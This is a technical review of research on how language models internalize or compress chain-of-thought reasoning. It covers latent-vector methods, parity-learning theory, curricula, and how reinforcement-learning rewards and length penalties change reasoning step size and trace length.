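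They use two copies of the same Qwen3 model, which can answer either with a long reasoning trace (thinking mode) or with just a short solution (non-thinking mode). The first copy, the teacher, writes traces in thinking mode, and the researchers keep those that lead to correct answers. The second copy, the student, starts in non-thinking mode. It sees only the question and writes its own response. At every token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, having also seen the first part of one of the saved traces. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

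loss = Σ KL(student's probabilities given the question ‖ teacher's probabilities given the question and the hidden part)

Both sets of probabilities also depend on what the student has written so far. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and in this direction it mainly penalizes the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. A teacher given the first half of a trace tends to continue from there, so the student learns to start from there too.

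The researchers trained separate students with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the trace hidden. One set learned from GSM8K and another from a graph-colouring task, in which the model must colour ten points so that no two connected points share a colour. The table shows accuracy and mean response length for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Model | GSM8K | Tokens | Graph colouring | Tokens |
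|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (thinking) | 94.2% | 2,332 | 91.9% | 6,185 |
| Student before training | 86.1% | 258 | 29.2% | 1,576 |
| 0% hidden | 93.5% | 1,061 | 92.3% | 6,369 |
| 30% hidden | 92.7% | 1,961 | 95.8% | 4,112 |
| 50% hidden | 92.8% | 1,536 | 97.0% | 3,772 |
| 70% hidden | 92.9% | 1,124 | 97.5% | 3,274 |
| 100% hidden | 91.4% | 302 | 11.5% | 67 |

With everything hidden, the GSM8K student used 302 tokens, about an eighth of the teacher's total, and lost less than three points. However, 302 tokens is easily enough for a worked solution to a school word problem, and the student already wrote 258 before training, so it did not learn to answer in one pass. Its gain also didn't carry over to the harder problems in AIME 2025, where it scored 17.8%, compared with 18.9% before training and 61.1% for the teacher.

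The student with 0% hidden is a useful control because its teacher was given nothing extra. On GSM8K, it generated less than half as many tokens as the teacher, and fewer than any of the students with 30% to 70% hidden, so those students' shorter responses are weak evidence that they internalized anything. In graph colouring, the control generated slightly more tokens than the teacher, while hiding part of the trace cut the length by a third to a half, so the hidden part clearly mattered there.

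It also improved accuracy. On denser graphs that need six colours, the student with 70% hidden got 79.5% right, compared with 45.4% for the teacher and 46.7% for the control. This may be because the saved traces all led to correct answers, so a teacher that has seen part of one gives better guidance. Kalwar and colleagues instead attribute the gain to training on the student's own attempts, but the control was trained that way too.

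Sample responses from the 8-billion-parameter students suggest that some of the "internalized" work reappears later in the text. The responses from the students with 30% and 50% hidden begin mid-thought, become confused, and then start again by colouring the first point. The response from the student with 70% hidden first lists colours for eight of the ten points, seven of which match its final answer, and much of the rest consists of checks. This looks more like a real increase in step size, though it is only one example.

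Kalwar and colleagues' comparison with SFT suggests that full internalization is feasible in graph colouring, although they infer the opposite because hiding the whole trace failed. A student trained by SFT to go straight from the question to the colouring got 88.7% right on the same kind of graphs, using only 68 tokens. It trained for 30,000 updates instead of 200 steps. Writing the answer also helps here, since the model lists the colours one at a time and can take the earlier ones into account. But the student generalized poorly, getting 11.4% right on the six-colour graphs, after training on graphs that needed at most four colours, and 0% on GSM8K.

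### Methods that feed hidden vectors back

Other methods remove the words of a trace but keep the serial computation. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, in which the model uses the output vector of its last layer directly as the next input, without choosing a token. As in stepwise internalization, training removes the written steps in stages, but it replaces each step with one or more of these vectors.

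The vectors carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, just as written tokens do. With six of them, the model makes seven passes in a row before it starts its answer. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, that allows a computation up to 84 layers deep. A model that solves a problem this way writes no readable steps, but it may have done far more computation than fits in one pass.

CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, also uses six fed-back vectors but trains them in a single stage. The same model learns to solve each problem either with a written trace or with the vectors. An extra loss makes its hidden state just before the answer similar in both cases. On GSM8K, GPT-2 Small scored 43.7% with the vectors and 44.1% with written traces. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.6% with the vectors and 61.6% with written traces.

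Hao and colleagues ran several comparisons that help to separate the effect of extra passes from the effect of gradual training. All of these are for GPT-2 on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy | How results return to the bottom layer |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 42.9% | As tokens |
| Coconut | 34.1% | As vectors |
| Coconut's stages, with fixed pause tokens | 24.1% | They don't |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | They don't |
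| Stepwise internalization (Deng and colleagues) | 30.0% | They don't |
| Answers only | 16.5% | They don't |

Pause tokens add positions but no serial depth, so Coconut's ten-point lead over them is fairly good evidence that feeding results back helps. Its lead over stepwise internalization is only about four points. Hao and colleagues note that stepwise internalization's token-by-token schedule and other refinements may make training easier, and adding those to Coconut might widen the gap.

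A more direct test is to remove the vectors from a trained model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since these models were trained with the vectors.

Removing the vectors is a more reliable test of whether the model uses them than reading them. Shen and colleagues translated CODI's vectors into their nearest tokens and often found the correct intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in a model with pause tokens, which doesn't feed its vectors back as input. So a model does not necessarily use a number that researchers can read from its vectors.

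On ProsQA, a test in which the model follows chains of statements such as "every dax is a wug", removing the vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports a drop of at most one percentage point in four pretrained models. These models could apparently find the answer in their first pass, and the vectors only carried it along. Small networks trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did depend on the vectors. Removing them lowered a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

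## Why skipped steps are hard to learn

A network can have enough layers to do several operations in one pass and still not learn to do so. The two-layer network that multiplies 4-digit numbers failed when trained on answers alone, but succeeded when also trained on the intermediate totals. Theorists study this problem with a simpler task called parity, where a partly correct method does no better than guessing. Their results suggest that leaving out steps can make the training signal too weak to learn from, but that removing the steps in a suitable order keeps it strong.

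### Parity

Each parity problem is a row of n numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. Their positions are the same in every problem, but the model has to discover them. Suppose k is 4 and the four inputs that matter are +1, −1, −1 and −1, so the answer is −1. Flipping any one of them would change the answer to +1. If the inputs are random, someone who knew only three of the four would have a 50% chance of giving the right answer.

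When the answer is the parity of 16 hidden positions among 30 inputs, there are about 145 million possible sets of positions. Training follows the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the average error. Any two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all possible input combinations, so the gradient barely depends on which set is right. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that gradient-based training with finite precision needs a large number of updates to solve parity without intermediate supervision. The examples do contain enough information, since a program that treated the task as a system of equations would need only a few dozen of them.

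A trace can multiply the numbers in pairs. In the example above, +1 × −1 = −1 and −1 × −1 = +1, and then −1 × +1 = −1. If k is a power of 2, the pairs form a tree with log₂ k levels and k − 1 products, each with two inputs. Kim and Suzuki showed that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if the loss includes the intermediate products and the model receives the correct earlier products as input.

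### How the signal fades

In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much signal remains when steps are left out. Each result has an interaction order, r, which is the number of inputs the model must consider together because no smaller group gives any information about the result. The final product in the example has order 2 if the trace contains the two earlier products, and order 4 if it doesn't. In parity, a step that merges g products has g + 1 inputs, so r = g + 1. Sums of random numbers modulo 23 work the same way, because all 23 totals remain equally likely until the last number is known.

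The calculation starts from an untrained network, which spreads its attention evenly over the m tokens in its context. Each token gets a weight of about 1/m. The part of the gradient that reveals an order-r dependency multiplies r of these weights, one for each input, so

signal ∝ m^(−r)

Chance patterns in the training examples add noise. With N examples, the noise is proportional to 1/(m × √N), apart from a logarithmic factor. For the signal to exceed the noise, N has to be larger than roughly

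m^(2(r − 1))

again up to a logarithm. In parity this equals m^(2g), so every extra product in a step multiplies the number of examples by m². With 100 tokens of context, and ignoring constants, the figures are:

| Products per step (g) | Order (r) | Signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² |

Skipping steps also shortens the context, which strengthens the signal, but usually not enough to offset a higher order. Cutting the context from 200 tokens to 100 reduces the requirement from 40,000 examples to 10,000 if the order stays at 2. If the order rises to 4, the requirement grows to 10¹².

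These figures describe the first gradient in a very simple network with one layer, no residual connections (which normally carry a layer's input past it), and attention that depends only on position. Later gradients could be stronger, because attention becomes less even as the network learns. Other methods could also need fewer examples. There are only about 3.9 million ways to choose 4 inputs out of 100, and a program that tried them all could find the right one with a few dozen examples.

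Pretrained models seem to need much less extra training to learn skipped steps. In the experiments of Matsutani and colleagues, coarser arithmetic steps took more training, but far less than 10,000 times as much for each extra operation. A pretrained model has already learned something about which tokens matter, so its attention isn't spread evenly across them when fine-tuning starts.

### Problems with a shortcut

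Merging steps doesn't always raise the order. Li and colleagues give the example of linking "Louvre" to "Europe". A written explanation might go through Paris and France, but a model that has often seen "Louvre" and "Europe" together can learn to associate them directly. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible. In an irreducible problem, such as parity or most arithmetic, the answer depends on all the inputs at once and no such association exists. This difference could explain why models lose less accuracy on common-sense questions than on mathematics when they stop writing steps.

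To check this on real data, the researchers measured how much a group of words in a question reveals about the answer beyond what smaller groups reveal. Larger groups added more in GSM8K than in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. But the two sets are hard to compare this way, because there is much more to reveal about a rare numerical answer than about a yes or no.

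A model can shorten a chain of facts only if it has seen the two ends together. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 kinds of relation. The networks then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in one pass. They needed 20,000 examples to learn questions with two relations, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four.

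The networks needed more examples mainly because there were more possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every four-relation question, 20,000 examples were again enough. More relations also required more layers, because the networks looked up one person after another in successive layers.

### Guiding the hidden steps

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, NatBool-DAG, to test hidden reasoning on problems that should have no shortcuts. Each problem is a random network of logical rules (AND, OR, XOR and NOT), retold as a story about something like a medical diagnosis. The model has to decide whether a final statement is true or false, which takes 3 to 10 steps. The benchmark has 9,615 training problems and 1,962 test problems.

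The researchers replaced the whole trace with 20 latent tokens, which are extra positions that hold vectors instead of words. In the plain version, these vectors start out the same for every problem, and only the loss on the answer affects what the network computes there. Their own method, ALiCoT, adds a second loss that pulls each latent token towards the network's representation of the matching written step:

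loss = loss on the answer + 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Models that wrote full traces got every problem right. The models without written steps had these average accuracies:

| Model | Plain latent tokens | ALiCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 94.3% |
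| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.5% | 71.3% |

ALiCoT also reached 86.9% with Llama-3.2-3B, but the published baseline for that model is a copy of another row, so the size of the gain is unknown. A version that, like Coconut, feeds hidden vectors back as input got only 45.9% with Qwen3-0.6B. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the vectors. Guessing true or false would score about 50%, so the model may also have sometimes failed to give a valid answer.

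Guidance clearly helped the Qwen models, but NatBool-DAG is a weak test of the theory. If the order grew with the number of steps, accuracy with plain latent tokens should fall on longer problems, but Qwen3-0.6B scored 68.6% on 3-step problems and 70.6% on 10-step problems.

The problems may have more shortcuts than the researchers intended. In their published example, which has a depth of seven, a patient needs surgery if either of two findings is present. Each finding is present only if a third one contradicts itself, which is impossible. So the answer is false whatever the lab reports contain, and a model could work that out from three rules.

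Parity has no such shortcuts, so it is a better test. On a 16-bit version, training with plain latent tokens took longer as the researchers hid more levels of the tree, and needed up to 314,000 training steps to reach 100% accuracy. ALiCoT took at most 33,400. On this task, ALiCoT's second loss trained the network to predict the missing products from its latent tokens, so the network could still learn from results of order 2.

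### Hiding one level at a time

ALiCoT supplies the intermediate results throughout training. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that training can also withdraw them gradually. Their method, Log-ICoT, is a variant of stepwise internalization that hides a whole level of the parity tree at each stage. With 16 hidden inputs, the tree has 15 products and training has four stages:

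| Stage | Products hidden from the trace | Products still shown | What the next layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 8 products of two inputs |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 products of those results |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 2 products of those results |
| 4 | 14 | 1 (the answer) | The answer |

Removing the products one at a time would take 15 stages, by the researchers' count. In general, Log-ICoT needs L = log₂ k stages and L layers.

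In the first stage, layer 1 learns to multiply the right pairs of inputs. Its attention averages the two numbers in each pair, and a fixed function turns the average into their product. If the numbers are equal, the average is +1 or −1 and the function gives +1. If they differ, the average is 0 and the function gives −1.

Training then replaces the first eight products in the trace with zeros but keeps their positions. Layer 1 computes the products at those positions, and layer 2 can read them as if they were still in the text. So every layer learns a dependency of order 2, however large k is.

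The theorem covers cases where k grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs. Each stage needs a single update and on the order of n^(2 + ε) examples, where ε is any small positive number. For large n, the trained network then has a very high probability of computing parity with only a tiny error. The n² matches Li and colleagues' formula for order 2. If 64 of 100 inputs are hidden, training takes six stages of roughly 10,000 examples each, ignoring ε and constants.

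Huang, Zhu and colleagues also check that their network meets the conditions of Kim and Suzuki's hardness result, so training it only on answers, with any polynomial number of examples and updates, would leave it doing essentially no better than guessing. Depth can't be the reason, because the network has the same number of layers whether or not its training includes the intermediate steps.

The result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues. In their analysis, the order rises when the network has to skip results it hasn't yet learned to represent, but Log-ICoT hides a result from the text only after a layer has learned to compute it. Latent tokens can also do more in a deep network than in their one-layer network, where a fixed vector adds no information about the problem. With several layers, even a row of zeros is useful, because earlier layers can store results at those positions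 for later ones.

The proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer. Training changes only the attention weights, and attention depends only on position. A custom mask lets each product draw only on lower levels of the tree, and fixed gates assign one level to each layer. The mask and gates give the network much of the tree's layout in advance, but it still has to find the hidden inputs. After every update, the training program rounds the weights to whole numbers, which keeps small errors from building up and finished layers from changing.

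In an experiment with 30 inputs, 16 of them hidden, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy on new problems. The researchers used AdamW and 500 updates per stage instead of one. By the end, each layer attended to the correct pairs. The experiment shows that the method works with more ordinary training, but the network had the same simplifications as the one in the proof.

Ordinary reasoning has no ready-made tree, so developers would need another way to decide what to hide at each stage. Eight products can be hidden together because none depends on another, so one layer can compute them all at once. If the trace instead gave a running product, each result would depend on the one before. The tree would become a chain of 15 levels, and the same method would need 15 stages and 15 layers. Chains of mixed additions and multiplications have this form unless the network learns to regroup them.

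### Too few layers or too little signal

A network with too few layers fails however well it trains. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) shows this with a looped transformer. The task is to determine whether a path connects two points in a graph, and a mask lets each repetition of the layers carry information across only one link. Accuracy stayed at the 50% expected from guessing until the number of repetitions matched the number of links, then jumped to nearly 100%. This pattern held for up to eight links, although the model was trained on no more than five.

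In a wider version of Chen's network, adding a small loss on the final answer after every repetition reduced accuracy on ten-link paths from 84% to 50%. The network could not determine after a single repetition whether a twelve-link path existed, but it still got 69% of those cases right, apparently because it had learned to guess from other features of the graph. Unlike ALiCoT, this loss trained the network to give the final answer early and provided no target for the intermediate results.

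In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found failures caused by a lack of signal. In their task, several branches of equal length extend from a starting point. The model sees a shuffled list of links and the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch in a single pass. They trained each model on branches of one length, using only the answers. An eight-layer network trained from scratch could learn branches of three links but not four, and using 16 or 32 layers didn't help.

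Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned branches of up to five links. When trained directly on six, seven or eight links, the large models did no better than guessing, but models that had first learned shorter branches did better than chance on up to eight. The large models evidently had enough layers for these problems but had failed to find the method from answers alone. When training included the written path, they learned branches of 20 links within about 20 updates.

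Xu and colleagues also tried stepwise internalization on the small network. With two branches, this raised the number of links the network could handle from three to six. With more branches, it still handled no more than three, which they attribute to limited capacity. That may be right in some cases, but a breakdown in training seems a better explanation for the result at seven links and two branches, where the network got every answer wrong and guessing between the branches would have given 50%.

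A curriculum can also start with easier problems instead of written steps. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to choose the next step in a proof made of rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", with invented words for the categories. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model has to search ahead to tell the right next step from a wrong one. Whenever a model got 98% of recent problems right, they raised the maximum lookahead.

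Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with a lookahead of up to 256 when the lookahead in training increased by 8 at a time. When it trained on the full range from the start, accuracy levelled off at about 45%, even though that range included easy problems. Larger increases were risky, as in stepwise internalization. Training stalled at a lookahead of 128 with increases of 64, and at 192 with increases of 32.

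Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so it can't be following 256 links at one per layer. It may join links in pairs, as in the parity tree, which would take eight rounds. The small networks of Yao and colleagues looked up facts one at a time, so they needed more layers for every additional relation. A curriculum reduced the data they needed, but the amount still grew quickly with the number of relations.

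*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) uses a curriculum that adds one relation at a time and stops when a model can't reach 95% accuracy. It calls the largest number of relations the model has learned its learnable recursion depth. A model may stall because it has too few layers or because training didn't produce a way to use them for more relations.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues have evidence that training accounts for at least part of the limit on a model's lookahead. Progress slowed as training continued, and they fitted curves to estimate the maximum each model would reach. For Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated maximum was 324 when it started from pretrained weights and 120 when it started from random ones, with the same number of layers. Two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, both have 24 layers, but their estimated maxima were 51 and 82. The estimates are extrapolations,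 and some go well beyond the data. For example, a larger Pythia model had an estimated maximum of 235 but had reached only 133.

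## How rewards for correct answers split and merge steps

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need the planned schedule that curricula and staged deletions follow. The model tries steps of different sizes, and training makes the ones that lead to correct answers more common. Steps can therefore get smaller or larger, depending on which size the model handles more reliably, even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

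### How rewards change the mix of traces

A model trained by SFT on a mixture of fine and coarse traces will write both kinds, in roughly the proportions of its training data. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied how rewards shift those proportions. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on a parity task with 50 inputs, all of which affected the answer. A quarter of the examples had a long trace with the running product after each number, so g was about 1. The rest gave only the final product, which combines 49 multiplications in a single step.

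The networks soon learned to write correct long traces, but they never learned to compute the answer in one step, so their short responses were guesses. With random sampling, a quarter of the responses were long, as in the training data. Accuracy was 62.5%, because the long traces were right and the short ones were right half the time. When the researchers always picked the most likely token, the networks wrote only short responses and did no better than guessing, even after about 13 million examples.

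A long trace starts by repeating the first input, and half of the short guesses match that input by chance. Suppose 25% of the responses in the data are long traces and the first input is +1. Then 25% of all responses start with +1 and continue, while 37.5% start with +1 and stop there. Stopping is more likely than continuing unless long traces make up more than a third of the data. Tsilivis and colleagues observed a threshold close to one third.

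They then switched to reinforcement learning. The simplest of their three algorithms, STaR, keeps the model's correct attempts and trains on them as if they were ordinary examples. If it keeps every long trace and half of the short ones, the share of long traces rises from 25% to 40% in one round. In general,

new odds of a long trace = old odds × (accuracy of long traces / accuracy of short traces)

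The ratio here is 2, so the odds double each round, and one round takes the model past the threshold. Even if only one response in a million were long at first, about 19 rounds would be enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a result of this form for a chain of simple linear models, provided that long traces are not exponentially rare in the training data.

In the experiments, accuracy quickly rose from chance to 100% and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Each token of a long trace is a result, so the token count also measures step size here. But when reinforcement learning started too early, responses sometimes grew without becoming accurate, presumably because the network had not yet learned to compute the small steps.

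### Splitting pairs of operations

The small steps in that experiment were already in the training data. Matsutani and colleagues tested whether RLVR could produce a step size that was missing from the SFT examples. They started with 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models that had learned to write operations only in pairs, and so failed on problems with an odd number of operations. They then trained them with GRPO on problems with 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations. The models learned to handle the leftover operation, and could also do so on test problems with every odd number of operations from 25 to 103.

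The formula for the odds suggests why such a change can be fast once it starts. A rollout that handles the leftover operation correctly is nearly always right, while one that doesn't has a 1 in 23 chance, so the odds could grow by a factor of about 23 per round. If one rollout in 10,000 handled it correctly at first, such rollouts would become the majority after about three rounds of STaR. GRPO shifts the odds in the same direction, but with smaller updates. On problems with an even number of operations, pairs already work well, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reward does little to change the model.

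Getting started is harder because lucky guesses are rewarded too. With eight rollouts per problem and 23 possible answers, about 30% of groups contain at least one correct answer by luck. If a group has only one correct answer, GRPO gives it a score of about +2.65. Until useful traces become more common, most of the traces that training reinforces are ones that reached the correct answer by luck.

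Response length rose sharply when the reward began to improve, then fell as training converged. On problems with 10, 12 and 14 operations, length stayed nearly constant. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first split all the pairs into single operations, then returned to pairs, with one step for the leftover operation. For a problem with 15 operations, that would mean going from 7 steps to 15 and then down to 8.

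This account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the length of the responses. Repeated steps, or extra steps after the answer, would also make responses longer for a while. The published examples all come from the end of training, so they confirm only the final stage. If the models did return to pairs, accuracy may not have been the reason, since both step sizes can work well. Another possible reason is that training included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which wrote in pairs.

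One of the final examples is a problem with 25 operations. The Qwen model trained on composed traces writes twelve steps of two operations each and then "10 + 2 = 12", so its average g is about 1.9. The Llama model ends with "10 * 1 + 2 = 12". Multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result, but it lets the model keep writing two operations per step. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RLVR can break coarse steps into their parts, and the Qwen example supports this. The Llama example shows that a model can get the same reward by adding an unneeded operation to the last step so that it fits the old format.

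The reward started to rise after fewer updates in models trained on implicit traces than in those trained on composed traces. Matsutani and colleagues think that composed traces tie a model more closely to the format of its examples, and they cite the higher entropy of the composed models' predictions as evidence. But higher entropy normally means that a model tries more alternatives, which should make it easier to leave a format.

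The difference in trace formats is a simpler explanation. In the same 25-operation problem, the last pair is written "14 - 2 - 2 = 10" in the composed trace and "12 - 2 = 10" in the implicit one. The leftover step, "10 + 2 = 12", has the same form as the implicit step, with one operation and one result. A model trained on implicit traces therefore only has to write this form without a hidden operation before it, while a model trained on composed traces has to write a kind of step that was absent from its SFT data.

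The researchers also tried other starting points. Models that had seen single-operation steps in SFT, alone or mixed with composed steps, improved on odd-length problems too. A model trained only on answers did not improve, presumably because it never sampled a useful trace and its correct answers were lucky guesses, which left training with no useful steps to reinforce.

Matsutani and colleagues see the splitting as evidence that reinforcement learning can find solutions that the original model did not have. That claim seems too strong, because the pretraining data for the Qwen and Llama models must have included a great deal of one-step arithmetic. RLVR may have restored the one-step arithmetic that SFT had suppressed.

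### Selecting the most accurate step size

Rewards can also favour larger steps. Wu and colleagues started with a small GPT-2-style network trained on an equal mixture of trace lengths, then trained it further on nested sums with 24 additions. They used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward, and again rewarded only correct answers. Over 40 updates, the network used five steps more and more often, which was also the number of steps that gave the highest accuracy.

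Their theory treats each step size as an option with a fixed accuracy. Training adjusts a preference for each option, and the preferences determine how often the model samples it. The formula for the update simplifies to

change in preference ∝ how often the model samples the option × (accuracy of the option − average accuracy)

An option therefore becomes more common only if it is more accurate than the model's current average, which rises as the worst options disappear. The next table applies this to the measured accuracies, first with all five options equally common and then with only the best three left.

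| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Difference from average, all five | Difference from average, best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 96% | +7.6 | +1 |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | +6.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | +5.6 | −1 |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | +0.6 | – |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | −20.4 | – |

Single additions should become rare quickly. Steps of two additions become slightly more common at first, then start to decline once single additions are rare. The model should take much longer to choose among the last three options, because their accuracies are so close. Wu and colleagues prove that, with small enough updates, the model ends up always choosing the most accurate option.

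The proof assumes that accuracies stay the same during training. In practice, a model gets better at the steps it practises, so an early preference could reinforce itself. The model also has to be sampling the best step size already. That was easy in this experiment because a single control token sets the step size. In ordinary reasoning, a model would have to change many separate decisions to change its step size.

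Wu and colleagues counted steps here, so this is direct evidence that RLVR can raise g. But the published results list only the five options in the table, and the most accurate is also the coarsest, so the experiment can't fully separate a preference for accuracy from a general drift towards shorter traces. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they argue that reinforcement learning can make up for SFT traces whose length doesn't suit the model. Their result fits this claim, but a test in which the best step size lay in the middle of the range would be more convincing.

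### Where trace length settles

Most evidence from larger models is about response length. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on LeetCode-2K, a set of programming problems, and its responses got shorter as accuracy improved. They interpret this as the same preference for fewer steps. But they measured only response length in this experiment, and the model may have explained its programs less without taking fewer reasoning steps.

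*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* examines the length at which responses settle as training continues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Responses settled at greater lengths on harder problems, and three smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Within the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, larger models settled at shorter lengths. Five reinforcement-learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, behaved differently at first but led to similar final lengths. The paper concludes that the task and the model determine the final length, and that the algorithm only helps to reach it.

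These runs lasted at most 50 updates, so a length that looked stable might have changed with more training. The researchers also capped responses at 2,048 tokens for most models and 8,196 for Qwen3. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer presumably earns no reward, so the cap discourages long responses.

The study measured length in tokens, so the differences could reflect the number of operations or repetition as well as step size. The paper calls the settled length optimal, but a length can stop changing during training without being the most accurate.

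In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero got steadily longer during training. It had trained this model by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without SFT. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that many people saw the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" when given 500 questions from MATH. These phrases became more common after reinforcement learning, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. More frequent checking would also lengthen responses without changing g.

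Traces can grow in one case and shrink in another if each model and task has a preferred length, because the direction of change then depends on the length at which training begins. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to explain its work before the LeetCode experiment, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model. The parity experiment suggests that longer traces can become dominant when they are rare in the training data but more often correct.

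### Length bias in the loss

Part of the growth may also come from the way GRPO calculates its updates. For each rollout, GRPO divides the score by the number of tokens:

weight of each token = score of the rollout / number of tokens in the rollout

Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct, so each wrong rollout has a score of −0.58. Each token gets a weight of −0.0029 in a wrong rollout of 200 tokens, and −0.00029 in one of 2,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the shorter rollout ten times as strongly. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why wrong responses get longer during training.

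The division has the opposite effect on correct answers, because each token of a shorter rollout gets a larger boost. In the four-operation chain from the start, the composed trace has 18 symbols and the explicit trace has 20. If both reach the right answer, each symbol of the composed trace gets about 11% more weight. GRPO can therefore slightly favour coarser steps among correct traces, even with no length term in the reward.

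Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It leaves out the division by length and uses a simpler score:

score = reward − mean reward of the group

Both wrong rollouts in the example now have a weight of −0.25 on every token, so the penalty per token no longer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

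With this correction, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way for 27 hours on eight graphics processors got 43.3% right on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues measured response length and accuracy but not step size. Their results are good evidence that the loss caused some of the growth in the length of wrong answers, but don't show how much it contributed in R1-Zero, which Liu and colleagues did not retrain.

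The bias occurs in PPO code as well as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length. If Wu and colleagues' software did the same, it may have helped their network favour five steps over six, which were only one percentage point less accurate.

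Wand AI's *From Prolixity to Precision* describes another source of bias in PPO. The setting λ controls how quickly the effect of the final reward fades for tokens further from the end. When λ is below 1, PPO favours long responses among wrong answers and short ones among correct answers. Hard problems produce mostly wrong answers, so responses can grow longer early in training, or again later when only the hard problems are left. A longer response may also occasionally reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces the extra length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* set λ to 1 in its PPO runs, so this bias did not affect them.

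## How length penalties work

Developers who want shorter traces can add a length penalty to the reward. The penalty may apply to tokens, paragraphs or words such as "Wait", and its strength may be fixed or depend on how long the model's other attempts were. A model can lower any of these counts without merging operations into larger steps, so whether steps grow depends partly on how the penalty is designed.

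### Charging for tokens

The simplest penalty charges a correct answer a fixed price γ per token:

reward = 1 − γ × tokens if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct rollout with the other correct rollouts for the same question:

reward = 1 − α × sigmoid((tokens − mean) / standard deviation) if correct, and 0 if wrong

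The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct rollouts. The sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, gives 0.5 for a rollout of average length and close to 1 for an unusually long one. The strength α is below 1, so even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

They then score each rollout by the leave-one-out method, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards:

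score = reward − mean reward of the other rollouts in the group

Suppose a group has four rollouts. A, B and C are correct, with 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and D is wrong, with 200. With γ = 0.0005 and α = 0.2, the results are:

| Rollout | Tokens | Fixed price: reward | Fixed price: score | Relative penalty: reward | Relative penalty: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 400 | 0.80 | +0.37 | 0.95 | +0.37 |
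| B (correct) | 600 | 0.70 | +0.23 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| C (correct) | 800 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.85 | +0.23 |
| D (wrong) | 200 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.90 |

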